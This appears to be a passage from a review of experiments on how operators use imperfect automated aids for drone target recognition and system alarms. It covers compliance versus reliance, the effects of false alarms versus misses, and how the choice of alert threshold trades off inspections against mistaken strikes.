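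The strategies are easiest to compare with numbers. These are the results each would produce for the person at 1.5 and the aid at 2.0, with neutral thresholds, unrelated errors and equal numbers of targets and non-targets:

| Strategy | Joint d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight each judge's evidence by sensitivity | 2.50 |
| Weight both judges' evidence equally | 2.47 |
| Adjust one's own threshold to the aid's yes or no | 2.27 |
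| Report a target unless both judges say there is none | 2.19 |
| Always follow the better judge | 2.00 |
| When they disagree, follow the aid as often as it is reliable | 1.91 |
| When they disagree, toss a coin | 1.74 |

Participants' sensitivity with the aid was closest to what the two least efficient strategies predicted. They did about equally well whether the aid gave a plain answer or a graded one. This doesn't show that anyone used those strategies, because different habits can produce the same average. But a person who did follow either of the last two strategies in the table would do worse than by accepting every answer from the aid.

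*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports a similar shortfall when people search images of luggage. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports one when people decide whether two photographs show the same face, with performance again closest to the worst strategies. Both tasks are reasonably similar to target recognition because the person has to interpret a picture. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley presented the aid's judgements in different formats, but this did not improve how people used the judgements.

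People rely more on better aids, but they seem to adjust too little. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people accepted more alerts without checking them as the share of correct alerts rose. They likewise accepted more of the aid's silences as those became more reliable. In several studies that Bartlett and McCarley review, people responded to the aid by shifting their decision thresholds in the right direction, but by less than was ideal.

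If people adjust too little, they should waste most of the benefit when the aid is very good. *Leaving money on the table* tested this with 127 participants, varying the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Performance was below the ideal in every condition. It was furthest below when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which are the conditions where an operator has most to gain from the aid.

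People can appear to use a poor aid well while gaining little from it. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved their judgements, but the 60% aid did not. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University, reports that people came closer to ideal use as the aid got worse, but only because the ideal way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it. For a person with a d′ of 1.5, a 60% aid could raise the combined d′ of person and aid to 1.58 at most, while a 96% aid could raise it to 3.8. An experiment would need a great many trials to detect an improvement of 0.08, so the theory predicts the lack of a measured benefit at 60%.

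### Two hours with four drones

The participants in the dot experiments had no other task. Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues tested a good aid and a poor one in the ALOA simulation, in a two-hour mission with four drones (*The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, 2016), and published a fuller analysis in 2019. The 131 participants were psychology students at the University of Central Florida, with an average age of about 20. The aid was right 86.7% of the time for 67 of them and 60% of the time for the other 64. The researchers chose these levels to be well above and well below Wickens and Dixon's 70%. Everyone trained for an hour with the aid they would use in the mission.

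Students with the better aid judged weapon releases more accurately than those with the poor aid, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Their advantage in counting symbols was slightly smaller. They also rated their workload lower, at an average of 32.26 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 39.65 for those with the poor aid. Both averages are below the midpoint, as expected for a mission designed to be dull. The students with the poor aid became more worried during the session, while the others did not.

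The experiment had no group without an aid, so it shows that a more reliable aid is better than a less reliable one, but not whether the 60% aid was worse than no aid.

The groups differed far more in how often they confirmed the aid's recommendation, by about 2.5 standard deviations on weapon release and 3.5 on counting. At least some of this gap reflects the aids' accuracy rather than trust, since a student who ignored the aid and answered every image correctly would have agreed with the better aid 86.7% of the time and with the worse one 60% of the time. Agreement is a reasonable measure of dependence within one group, but a risky one for comparing groups whose aids differ in quality.

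On the weapon-release task, students in both groups agreed with the aid less often as time went on, and the decline was steeper with the 60% aid. The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by accepting more of the aid's recommendations. At first the students agreed with the aid more often than it was right, but by the end they agreed less often than it was right. Agreement showed no clear trend on the counting task.

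Accuracy on weapon release also fell, but it did not follow the same pattern as agreement. With the 60% aid, it was fairly stable for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes, when the students could see on the map that the drones were near the end of their routes. The better aid produced a similar but smaller dip.

The researchers suggest that evaluating the aid's advice is itself a task, and that tired people stop doing it. That would be a poor way to save effort, especially when the advice is right 87% of the time. Agreement may also have fallen partly because students let more images expire unopened after the first 45 minutes, and they could not confirm recommendations on those images. But the two groups neglected images about equally, so this wouldn't explain why agreement fell faster with the poor aid. Students with that aid had 24 wrong recommendations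 to notice on the weapon-release task, against 8 in the other group, and may have learned that it was often wrong. The exact shape of these trends is uncertain because each quarter of an hour contained only seven to nine images of each type.

### Trained operators and a 90% aid

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 qualified Army drone operators with an average of six years' experience. Each operator controlled the camera of one simulated Gray Eagle for an hour, searching for a person in a busy civilian area. As a second task, they tried out a new system that reported the positions of armoured personnel carriers, looking at each reported position to confirm or deny that a vehicle was there. The system was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11, and its errors were false alarms.

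The two groups did not differ on either of two standard trust questionnaires, but on two individual questions, operators with the 90% system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. Because of COVID-19, the researchers recruited only 11 operators per group, fewer than planned. This gave them only about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as large as they had expected, so the result is weak evidence that reliability makes no difference to trust. It does suggest that a difference of 20 percentage points isn't always obvious to an experienced operator in an hour. If the system raised ten alerts, one group would have seen one false alarm and the other three.

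The operators came to the laboratory in the evening, after a duty day of at least 12 hours. Wilson and colleagues found that the gap in trust between the two systems was largest among the most tired operators. They connect this with the ALOA result, where agreement with the poor aid fell fastest. The connection is possible, but the study had only 22 people, which leaves about four for each combination of the two groups and three fatigue levels.

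### Nearly perfect aids

An operator with a very reliable aid has little chance to learn how it fails. If an aid is right 99% of the time and its errors are random, more than half of operators who see 60 images will see no mistakes. First failures are also hard to study, because each participant has only one. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared two kinds of first failure after a long run of correct advice. Wrong advice tested whether people would follow it anyway, and missing advice tested whether they were still watching the raw information. In target recognition, these would correspond roughly to a box around the wrong vehicle and a missing box around the right one.

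Such failures can occur even when an operator studies every image, although researchers often attribute them to complacency, meaning that people stop looking because the aid has always been right. An operator would catch few of a nearly perfect aid's errors because the aid is usually right when the two disagree. For example, if an operator alone is right 85% of the time, an aid is right 99% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and targets and non-targets are equally common, the aid is right in about 95% of disagreements. An operator who always went with their own judgement would make 150 errors in 1,000 images, compared with the aid's 10.

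If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this operator should overrule the aid only when the image favours the opposite answer by more than 99 to 1. That happens on about one in eight of the images the aid gets wrong, so the best possible operator would reduce the errors from 10 in 1,000 to slightly more than nine. Letting the operator zoom in, wait for a second pass or consult another sensor would help much more than asking the operator to be more vigilant, because it would raise the operator's accuracy on the doubtful image.

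The calculation changes if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If wrongly approving a strike is 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, the operator should refuse whenever the image looks even slightly more like a non-target than a target, regardless of the aid's mark. The operator would then catch 85% of the aid's false marks but also refuse 15% of its correct ones, or about 17 mistaken refusals for every false mark caught.

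## How false alarms and misses change what operators do

An operator supervising several drones, with other tasks waiting, has to decide whether to open an image before they can compare it with the aid's mark. The aid's earlier errors influence that decision.

### Compliance and reliance as separate responses

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, gave students a visual detection task in a simulated production plant, with a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), he analysed the two responses further, using the example of a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which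 can make an engine fail. The pilot has to decide what to do when the warning comes on (compliance) and whether to keep checking the engine while the warning is off (reliance).

In Wickens and colleagues' account, misses and false alarms change a pilot's behavior in different ways. After misses, the pilot learns that silence doesn't guarantee that all is well, so they start checking the raw data and do worse on tasks unrelated to the alarm. After false alarms, the pilot learns that dropping other work at once is often a waste of time, so they begin to finish the current job first or disregard the alarm.

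If this account is complete, false alarms should affect only compliance and misses should affect only reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) say that Meyer implied this independence without stating it outright, and that responding this way could be seen as best.

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that looking at the raw data costs the operator *c* in neglected work, that overlooking a real target costs *L*, and that a look always settles the matter. Looking is worthwhile after an alert if

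$$\text{PPV} \times L > c$$

and during silence if

$$(1 - \text{NPV}) \times L > c$$

The earlier aid searched 1,000 objects for 20 targets, missing two and raising 49 false alarms. Doubling the misses alone would add two errors, and doubling the false alarms alone would add 49.

| | Alerts that are right | Unmarked objects that are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Original aid | 27% | 0.21% |
| Twice as many false alarms | 16% | 0.23% |
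| Twice as many misses | 25% | 0.43% |

Doubling the aid's false alarms makes an alert much less likely to be right but barely changes the chance that an unmarked object is a target. Doubling its misses doubles that chance but has little effect on how likely an alert is to be right. An operator who weighed these odds would therefore respond differently to alerts after false alarms and to unmarked objects after misses.

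Moving the alert threshold changes both error rates at once. A lower threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, so operators should become slower to act on alerts and more willing to leave unmarked images alone. A clean test of whether the two kinds of error affect operators independently has to change one error rate and hold the other constant, which the early drone experiments did not quite do.

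### A health alarm on one simulated drone

Dixon and Wickens tested the account in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. The alarm monitored only the vehicle's health and did not help with the target search. Across the experiments, they varied the alarm's overall reliability and its balance of false alarms and misses.

They inferred compliance from how well and how quickly participants responded to system failures, and reliance from how well participants did on the other tasks, especially the target search. They assumed that a participant who doesn't trust a silent alarm to mean that all is well will watch the gauges and overlook things on the ground.

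With the less reliable alarms, false alarms were associated with poorer performance on the system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the concurrent tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are "relatively independent". Dixon, Wickens and McCarley describe a less clear separation in the same experiments. Misses affected only the measures of reliance, but false alarms appeared to affect the measures of both compliance and reliance. The concurrent tasks were too insensitive a measure to settle this statistically.

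Performance also reveals attention only indirectly. A pilot may overlook a bunker while looking directly at it in the camera view. A late response to an alarm may mean that the pilot ignored it for a while, or turned to the gauges at once and then checked them carefully. Recording eye movements helps to distinguish these possibilities.

### Where the pilots looked

In a 2005 experiment, Wickens and colleagues compared pilots who had no alarm, a perfect alarm, or one of two imperfect alarms, one giving mostly false alarms and the other mostly misses. Before the flights, the researchers told the pilots whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which error it would mostly make. Any difference between the groups may therefore come partly from the briefing rather than from experience with the alarm.

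The next table gives the share of time pilots spent looking at each window while they were flying and scanning but not inspecting a target.

| Window | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Map | 36.7% | 39.2% | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Health gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Message box | 4.1% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 11.9% |

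Pilots with a perfect alarm spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges as pilots with no alarm, and more time looking at the camera view. Pilots with an alarm that mostly missed failures watched the gauges even more than pilots with no alarm, and spent the least time of any group on the camera view. This fits Meyer's account of reliance, in which people go back to the raw data when an alarm misses failures.

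| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found, quiet stretches | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Failures reported, quiet stretches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time to report a failure, quiet stretches | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures reported, while inspecting a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to report a failure, while inspecting a target | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
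| Time to first look at the gauges, while inspecting a target | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

The last row of the table is the most direct measure of compliance. It shows how long pilots took to look at the gauges after the alert, or after the failure itself if they had no alarm. Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures took about four seconds, the same as pilots with a perfect alarm. Pilots whose alarm mostly gave false alarms took 16 seconds, almost as long as pilots with no alarm.

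During quiet stretches, pilots reported failures about twice as fast with either imperfect alarm as with no alarm. But while inspecting a target, they reported only 42% of failures with the alarm that mostly gave false alarms, compared with 92% with no alarm. Perhaps pilots with no alarm knew that they alone were monitoring the gauges, while the others expected a warning and then put off acting on it. This explanation is a guess, because Wickens and colleagues reported how pilots divided their gaze for the quiet stretches only.

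The gaze results are hard to explain by a single level of trust. Pilots who heard mostly false alarms were slower to turn to the gauges after an alert than pilots who experienced mostly misses, which is consistent with trusting the alarm less. But lower trust should also have made them watch the gauges more when the alarm was silent, and they watched them less (11.3% against 18.6%). False alarms and misses evidently affect operators differently.

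The statistical support for this is uneven. The differences among the groups in time to first look are large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The evidence is weaker for time on the camera view (p = 0.06 between the two imperfect alarms) and for bunkers found (p = 0.10 across all four groups). Although 39 pilots volunteered, the degrees of freedom in most of the tests imply a sample of about 30, or seven or eight per group. The p-values for pairs of groups match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double them.

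The gaze shares are approximate, because each column adds up to between 104% and 111%, but scaling the columns to 100% doesn't change the order of the groups. Pilots with a perfect alarm looked at the camera view more than pilots with no alarm but found slightly fewer bunkers, which is a bigger problem for the causal account. That may be noise in small groups, but the experiment still doesn't show that attention freed by an alarm improves target detection.

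Wickens and colleagues also estimated how long pilots spent verifying an alert, but the estimate is doubtful. Compared with the perfect alarm, the one that mostly gave false alarms delayed the first look by 11.5 seconds and the report by about 19 seconds. They attribute the 7.5-second difference to checking the gauges before responding. The same subtraction gives more than 10 seconds of checking for the alarm that mostly missed failures, even though its pilots had little reason to question an alert. Those pilots' average reporting time probably includes failures for which no alert sounded. Among pilots with no alarm, the average first look (19 seconds) came after the average report (11.5 seconds), so the two averages can hardly describe the same failures.

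### Why false alarms might reduce reliance too

False alarms seem to affect not only compliance but also what pilots do while the alarm is silent. Pilots who heard mostly false alarms spent about twice as much of their time watching the gauges as pilots with a perfect alarm, who largely left the gauges alone during silence. They watched almost as much as pilots with no alarm, although their alarm sounded for nine of the ten failures. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made pilots distrust the alarm in general.

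A simpler explanation is that it was sensible for the pilots to glance at the gauges occasionally, because the alarm also missed one failure and they knew in advance that it was imperfect. This would not apply to an alarm that gives false alarms but never misses a failure, yet Dixon and colleagues later found reduced reliance on such an alarm too. They consider several reasons for it.

One possible explanation is interruption. A system prone to false alarms sounds more often, and each sound can pull attention away from the current task whether or not the operator believes it. Colcombe, in a dissertation on alerts, notes that how much an alarm disrupts ongoing work varies greatly with the task. Dixon and colleagues suggest giving every group the same number of attention-grabbing events, which an experimenter could do with neutral tones. If the extra watching then disappeared, interruption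 would be the likely cause. In that case, a recognition aid that draws boxes silently should harm performance less than one that beeps.

Dixon and colleagues also suggest salience as an explanation. An operator who checks a false alarm sees the error at once, but may discover a miss much later or never. People who judge an aid by the errors they notice will give false alarms more weight, and may come to see the aid as generally error-prone without separating the two kinds of error. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people's dependence on an aid varies with how obvious its errors are. If salience is the reason, misses should also lower compliance when they are as obvious as false alarms.

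The 2005 experiment provides weak evidence against the idea that any conspicuous error lowers both responses, although it was not designed to test it. Whenever a pilot failed to report a system failure within 30 seconds, the screen flashed bright red and a loud alarm sounded, so misses that the pilot overlooked became hard to ignore. Pilots who had mostly misses still turned to the gauges within about four seconds of an alert. The evidence is weak because each of these pilots had only three misses.

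General distrust could also arise without any bias towards conspicuous errors. Many false alarms can mean that the designer set a low threshold, in which case misses should be rare and the operator can safely skip checking the raw data. They can also mean that the aid is bad at telling failures from normal readings, in which case it will probably miss some failures too. An operator who has heard three false alarms cannot tell which is true, and one who suspects the aid is bad has good reason to distrust it whether or not it gives an alert.

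Comparing individual operators would help to separate distrust from interruption. If distrust is the cause, the operators who are slowest to act on alerts should also watch the gauges most when there is no alert. If interruption is the cause, the reverse should be true, if anything, because operators who ignore alerts lose little time to them.

A burst of checking just after a false alarm could come from distrust or from the interruption itself. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), a doctoral dissertation, reports that people trusted an aid less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent. An experimenter could help separate the two explanations by measuring checking after correct alerts as well, since these interrupt the operator just as much but give no reason for distrust.

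Another possibility is that operators look at the gauges during silence to prepare for the next alert, since they can judge it faster if they already know roughly where the bars stand. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because false alarms made participants in their experiment slower to respond. But participants might have been even slower without preparation. A stronger test would show the relevant reading with each alert, so that operators had no need to check in advance. If they still watched the gauges during silence, preparation could not be the main cause.

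### When the aid marks the targets

In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) used an aid that detected military targets in the drone simulation while the operator also searched for them. Dixon and colleagues summarise a 2005 report by the same three researchers, in which the target-search aid made errors but the health alarm was perfect. False alarms disrupted the concurrent tasks at least as much as misses did, contrary to what independence predicts.

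This result may not mean that false alarms reduced reliance. The health gauges in the earlier experiments had green and red zones, so a pilot could dismiss a false alarm with a glance. Dismissing a false mark on a faint, camouflaged object takes longer, which leaves less time for other tasks. An operator who inspects every mark will therefore do worse on those tasks because of high compliance, even if they never search an unmarked image. With a recognition aid, performance on other tasks is a fair measure of reliance only while the aid is marking nothing.

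Eye tracking is also harder to interpret with a recognition aid. With the health alarm, operators looked at the gauges to check what the alarm monitored and at the camera view to do other work. An operator with a recognition aid inspects marked objects and searches for unmarked ones in the same picture. To separate compliance from reliance, an experimenter would have to record where in the picture the operator looked and whether the aid had marked anything there.

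## Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Lowering an aid's threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses, so it matters which kind of error does more harm. Experimenters can compare the two by giving one group an aid that makes only false alarms and another an aid that makes the same number of misses. The early Illinois drone experiments were poorly suited to this comparison because each pilot typically encountered only two or three errors of the more common kind.

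### Thirty-two false alarms or thirty-two misses

Dixon and colleagues replaced the drone task with a simpler one that could produce many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to stop a ball drifting towards the edges of a box. Below it, a gauge showed a changing value, and two numbers gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation. If the numbers were 5,500 and 800, the student had to report a failure as soon as the gauge went below 4,700 or above 6,300. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, with a bar for the thousands and a needle for the hundreds.

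Each student did 20 practice trials and 80 scored ones. Each trial lasted 30 seconds and had its own ideal value and deviation. Half of the trials contained a failure, which began 5 to 12 seconds after the start. One group had no aid, and the other three had an aid that played a voice saying "one" when it detected a failure.

| | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
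| Correct alerts | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Correct silences | 40 | 8 | 40 |

Both imperfect aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials (60%), counting correct silences. The false-alarm-prone aid was always right when it was silent, but only 56% of its alerts were right. The miss-prone aid was always right when it gave an alert, but only 56% of its silences were right. Dixon and colleagues told the students in advance which kind of error to expect. Each group had eight students, but the analysis left out one student in the miss-prone group whose tracking was unusually poor.

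| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a correct alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

The report's text gives a tracking error of 131 with the perfect aid and 98 with no aid, and describes this as a possible improvement. A larger error means worse tracking, so the report seems to have swapped the two figures. The table above puts them in the order that fits the description.

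Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were significantly slower and less accurate at detecting failures than students with the miss-prone aid. They were significantly worse than students with no aid. The miss-prone aid had no significant effect compared with no aid.

The students agreed with 35% of the aid's false alarms but only 5% of its misses. Over 80 trials, that means the average student with the false-alarm-prone aid reported about 12 failures that had not happened and overlooked about three real ones, compared with about seven and two for the average student with the miss-prone aid. The students caught nearly all the failures the aid missed because they were watching the gauge anyway.

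After a correct alert, students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about 1.3 seconds longer to respond than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge. Students with the miss-prone aid responded as fast as those with the perfect aid, so misses did not reduce compliance.

The effect on tracking is less certain. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only in the seconds before a failure or an alert. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid didn't need to watch for failures then, because their aid never missed one, but they still tracked significantly worse than students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. But the difference in tracking error between the two imperfect aids (243 against 182) was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that false alarms harm the concurrent task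 more than misses do.

This task also gave students a good reason to look at the gauge early, whether or not they trusted the aid. An alert came in nine trials out of ten and was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Students had to know the permitted range to judge an alert, so it made sense to work out the range at the start of each trial. Students with no aid reported failures in 0.82 seconds on average, which is too fast for anyone to have worked it out afterwards. This supports the preparation explanation that Dixon and colleagues doubted. However, preparation cannot fully explain the results, because students with the false-alarm-prone aid also seem to have tracked worse than students with no aid, who had to watch the gauge throughout. With eight people per group, differences in joystick skill may have contributed.

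An aid that sounds in 90% of trials is also unlike most recognition aids. In the earlier example with 20 targets in 1,000 objects, each alert was more likely to be wrong than in this experiment, but the aid marked only 67 objects, so it would seldom interrupt its operator.

### When the aid looks for targets

Wickens and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the recognition problem, in which drone operators had an aid for detecting military targets. The detection task was very difficult, and the researchers varied the aid's threshold and whether operators were to prioritize the target search or a concurrent task. An aid that was only 60% reliable still improved performance, so the 70% reliability cutoff did not hold here.

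Directing operators' attention to the false-alarm-prone aid worsened the combined performance of person and aid, perhaps because an operator who concentrates on the marks has more opportunities to accept a wrong one. Telling operators to pay closer attention to the aid is unlikely to fix a threshold that is too low. The choice of priority had larger effects with the miss-prone aid, possibly because those operators had to find most targets themselves, so the number they found depended on how hard they searched.

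In *Supervising Two Versus Four UAVs With Imperfect Automation*, Levinthal and Wickens (2005) tested imperfect aids with operators who supervised two or four simulated drones. Dixon and colleagues report that, as in the Illinois target-search experiment, false alarms disrupted concurrent tasks at least as much as misses did. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe list the study among those that did not find the expected harm to concurrent tasks from a higher miss rate.

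### Gunners who also operate a robot

The US Army planned an armoured vehicle with a crew of three and no dedicated operator for its ground robot, and an earlier workload analysis had suggested giving the robot to the gunner. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) had 24 students do both jobs with an aid for detecting targets. On one screen, the students searched the area around their moving vehicle, fired at hostile figures and called out any civilians they saw. On another, they used the robot to find targets elsewhere. A synthetic voice also asked them a question every 33 seconds.

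The aid used a vibrating belt and a symbol on the screen to show the direction of a hostile figure to the nearest 45 degrees. Each run lasted 15 minutes and contained ten hostile figures and ten civilians. For half the students, the aid signalled all ten hostile figures and gave eight false alarms. For the others, it signalled only two of the ten and gave no false alarms. Chen and Terrence counted both versions as 60% reliable.

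Each student did three runs with different robot tasks: watching video while the robot drove itself, examining still images as well, or driving the robot by joystick. These are the averages over the three:

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile figures found | 66% | 55% |
| Civilians found | 36% | 49% |
| Robot's targets found | 77% | 76% |

Chen and Terrence report that the robot task significantly affected all three measures, but that the aids did not differ significantly overall. The averages for the robot's targets combine opposite results. Students who examined still images found more targets with the miss-prone aid (74% against 64%), while those who drove the robot found more with the false-alarm-prone aid (77% against 64%).

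Students with the false-alarm-prone aid found only two thirds of the hostile figures, even though the aid had signalled every one. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students with a perfect aid found over 80%. The aid never signalled civilians, so the number of civilians a student found indicates how much they looked around without prompting. If students with the false-alarm-prone aid really did find fewer civilians, it may be because they received 18 alerts per run instead of two, and each alert sent them to look in a particular direction.

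The clearest result is that the better aid differed between students. They had rated, on a questionnaire, how well they could focus their attention and switch between tasks. Those who rated themselves highly found more hostile figures with the miss-prone aid, while those who gave themselves low ratings found more with the false-alarm-prone aid. The same was true of the robot's targets. The high raters also found more civilians with the miss-prone aid, but the low raters found about as many with either. Chen and Terrence call this pattern significant, but their test statistic (F = 3.602, with 1 and 16 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the 0.05 they state.

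Chen and Terrence suggest that people who struggle with several tasks at once follow the aid because they have to, so they do well if it signals every target and badly if it signals two out of ten. People who are confident in their multitasking search for themselves, so misses matter less to them, but they also disregard correct alerts from an aid that is often wrong. The two groups of students did not differ in their reported trust in the aid.

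This could explain why experiments disagree about which error is worse, but the evidence for it is thin. The degrees of freedom imply that the analysis divided the 24 students by aid, attentional control and spatial ability, which leaves about three people for each combination.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny gave operators of four ground robots a software adviser called RoboLeader. It recommended route changes, so the study did not test a target recognition aid. RoboLeader was 60% or 90% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The type of error affected target detection, route editing and awareness of the situation. Self-rated attentional control mainly affected the secondary tasks, communication and gauge monitoring. In the gunner experiment, attentional control significantly changed the effect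 of the aid on every task except communication. The type of error mattered in both studies, but they differ on which tasks attentional control affected.

### Cases where false alarms did less harm

Lowering the threshold improved performance in the experiments with cockpit conflict warnings, where it replaced six misses with six extra false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots had about 11% less tracking error at the lower threshold. The pilots also distinguished conflicts from non-conflicts better, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89. False alarms slowed their responses by about a second, but only in some conditions.

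The gain in sensitivity is too large to be a direct effect of the aid, which had a d′ of about 1.5 at the lower threshold. Even if a pilot combined their own evidence perfectly with the aid's, and their errors were unrelated, the pilot would need a d′ of about 3.0 alone to reach 3.38 with the aid. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots who responded later saw more of each conflict develop, but they leave much of the improvement unexplained. They compared two experiments with 12 different pilots in each, so the second group may have been better at the task to begin with.

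About 72% of the alerts in the second experiment were right, compared with 56% for the false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment. That might explain the different results, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that a low threshold would help where real events are rare. But in Colcombe's dissertation, which also varied the alert's threshold, the effect on concurrent tasks was the opposite, with more false alarms leading to worse tracking and less accurate working memory. The direction of the effect evidently depends on details that nobody has yet identified.

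Whether false alarms do more harm than misses may depend on how easily people notice the errors. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) studied aids that fail on tasks people find easy. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports that, in their study, easy misses and easy false alarms reduced trust by similar amounts. Müller points out that most studies in which false alarms did more harm used difficult detection tasks, where people may not notice a miss. This fits the idea that false alarms are worse mainly because they are easier to notice. The same may not hold for performance, since Müller also cites a 2025 study by Huegli and colleagues in which an object detector's mistakes reduced people's performance but not their trust.

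In Müller's own experiments, participants judged the aid instead of using it. They watched sequences of ten images with people near railway tracks (the first experiment had 33 participants). Red highlights showed whom an AI system had supposedly detected, although Müller had made all the highlights by hand. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. Müller told them that its only task was to find people and that it could not assess danger. Yet where the people in the images stood in relation to the tracks influenced the ratings more than any other factor in the three experiments.

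People therefore seem to judge an error partly by what it could lead to. With weapons, either a miss or a false alarm can kill someone. On a railway, a miss can kill someone but a false alarm usually causes a delay, so Müller expected that people might consider misses the greater problem.

Real aids can also make both errors in the same image, for example by marking a shed and missing the tank next to it. Müller describes an earlier fault-detection study in which the AI missed the fault and highlighted a harmless area at the same time. This did more harm than the sum of the two errors' separate effects. A plausible explanation is that the false mark draws attention away from the target. The gauge and gunner experiments couldn't detect this effect because they gave each group only one type of error.

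### Setting the threshold

Designers can rarely trade one miss for one false alarm, so knowing which error does more harm would not be enough to set a threshold. When targets are as rare as in the earlier example, preventing one more miss can add 49 false alarms.

Errors in these experiments also had mild consequences. A wrong report in the gauge experiment made the screen flash red. In the gunner experiment, a false alarm was an alert with no target present, not a civilian marked as an enemy. These studies therefore measure how much time and attention false alarms take up, and a designer has to account for the harm from mistaken strikes separately.

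That harm depends on what the operator does with each mark. Suppose that inspecting a mark costs *c* in neglected work, that a missed enemy costs *L*, and that striking a wrongly marked object costs *W* on average. *W* is large if many of those objects are civilians. Suppose also that the operator accepts a share *a* of correct marks and a share *q* of false ones, and finds a share *s* of unmarked targets alone, but never strikes an unmarked non-target. Marking a real target then saves (*a* − *s*)*L* − *c*, while marking anything else costs *c* + *qW*. The aid should mark an object only if

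$$\text{odds that it is a target} > \frac{c + qW}{(a-s)L - c}$$

The next table applies the rule to the aid with a d′ of about 2.9 and the set of 1,000 objects with 20 targets. For illustration, it assumes that missing an enemy is 100 times as bad as having to make an inspection. It also assumes that the operator accepts 90% of correct marks and 10% of false ones, and finds 30% of unmarked targets.

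| What a false mark can lead to | Lowest chance of a target worth marking | Targets marked, of 20 | False marks, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wasted inspection only | 1.7% | 19 | 79 |
| A strike as bad as a missed enemy | 16% | 15 | 13 |
| A strike ten times as bad as a missed enemy | 63% | 10 | 1 |

The same software should therefore have a low threshold for reconnaissance and a much higher one when its marks can lead to strikes. The usual advice to prefer false alarms to misses assumes that a false alarm only wastes time. In the last row, the best threshold leaves half of the targets unmarked. Experiments on operators cannot settle whether a mistaken strike is ten or a hundred times as bad as a missed enemy, because that is a moral and military judgement.

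The operator's ability to reject false marks is just as important. If the operator in the last row accepted only 1% of false marks, the lowest chance worth marking would fall from 63% to 16%. If the operator accepted 35%, like the students in the gauge experiment, it would rise to 86%. A designer who overestimates how often the operator will reject false marks will therefore set the threshold too low.

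Operators probably also accept a larger share of false marks when the threshold is stricter, since people check alerts less when most of them are right. In this example, the strictest threshold would still lead to the fewest mistaken strikes. Even if the operator accepted 35% of false marks at the strictest setting and 10% at the others, the expected number of mistaken strikes per 1,000 objects would be about 0.5 at the strictest setting, 1.3 at the middle one and 8 at the lowest.

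The software could use two thresholds instead of one, with a low threshold for marking possible targets for the operator to check and a high one for recommending a strike. The operator would see most of the possible targets, and the software would recommend a strike only on strong evidence. This would work only if operators did not treat the marks as recommendations, and none of these experiments tested whether they do.

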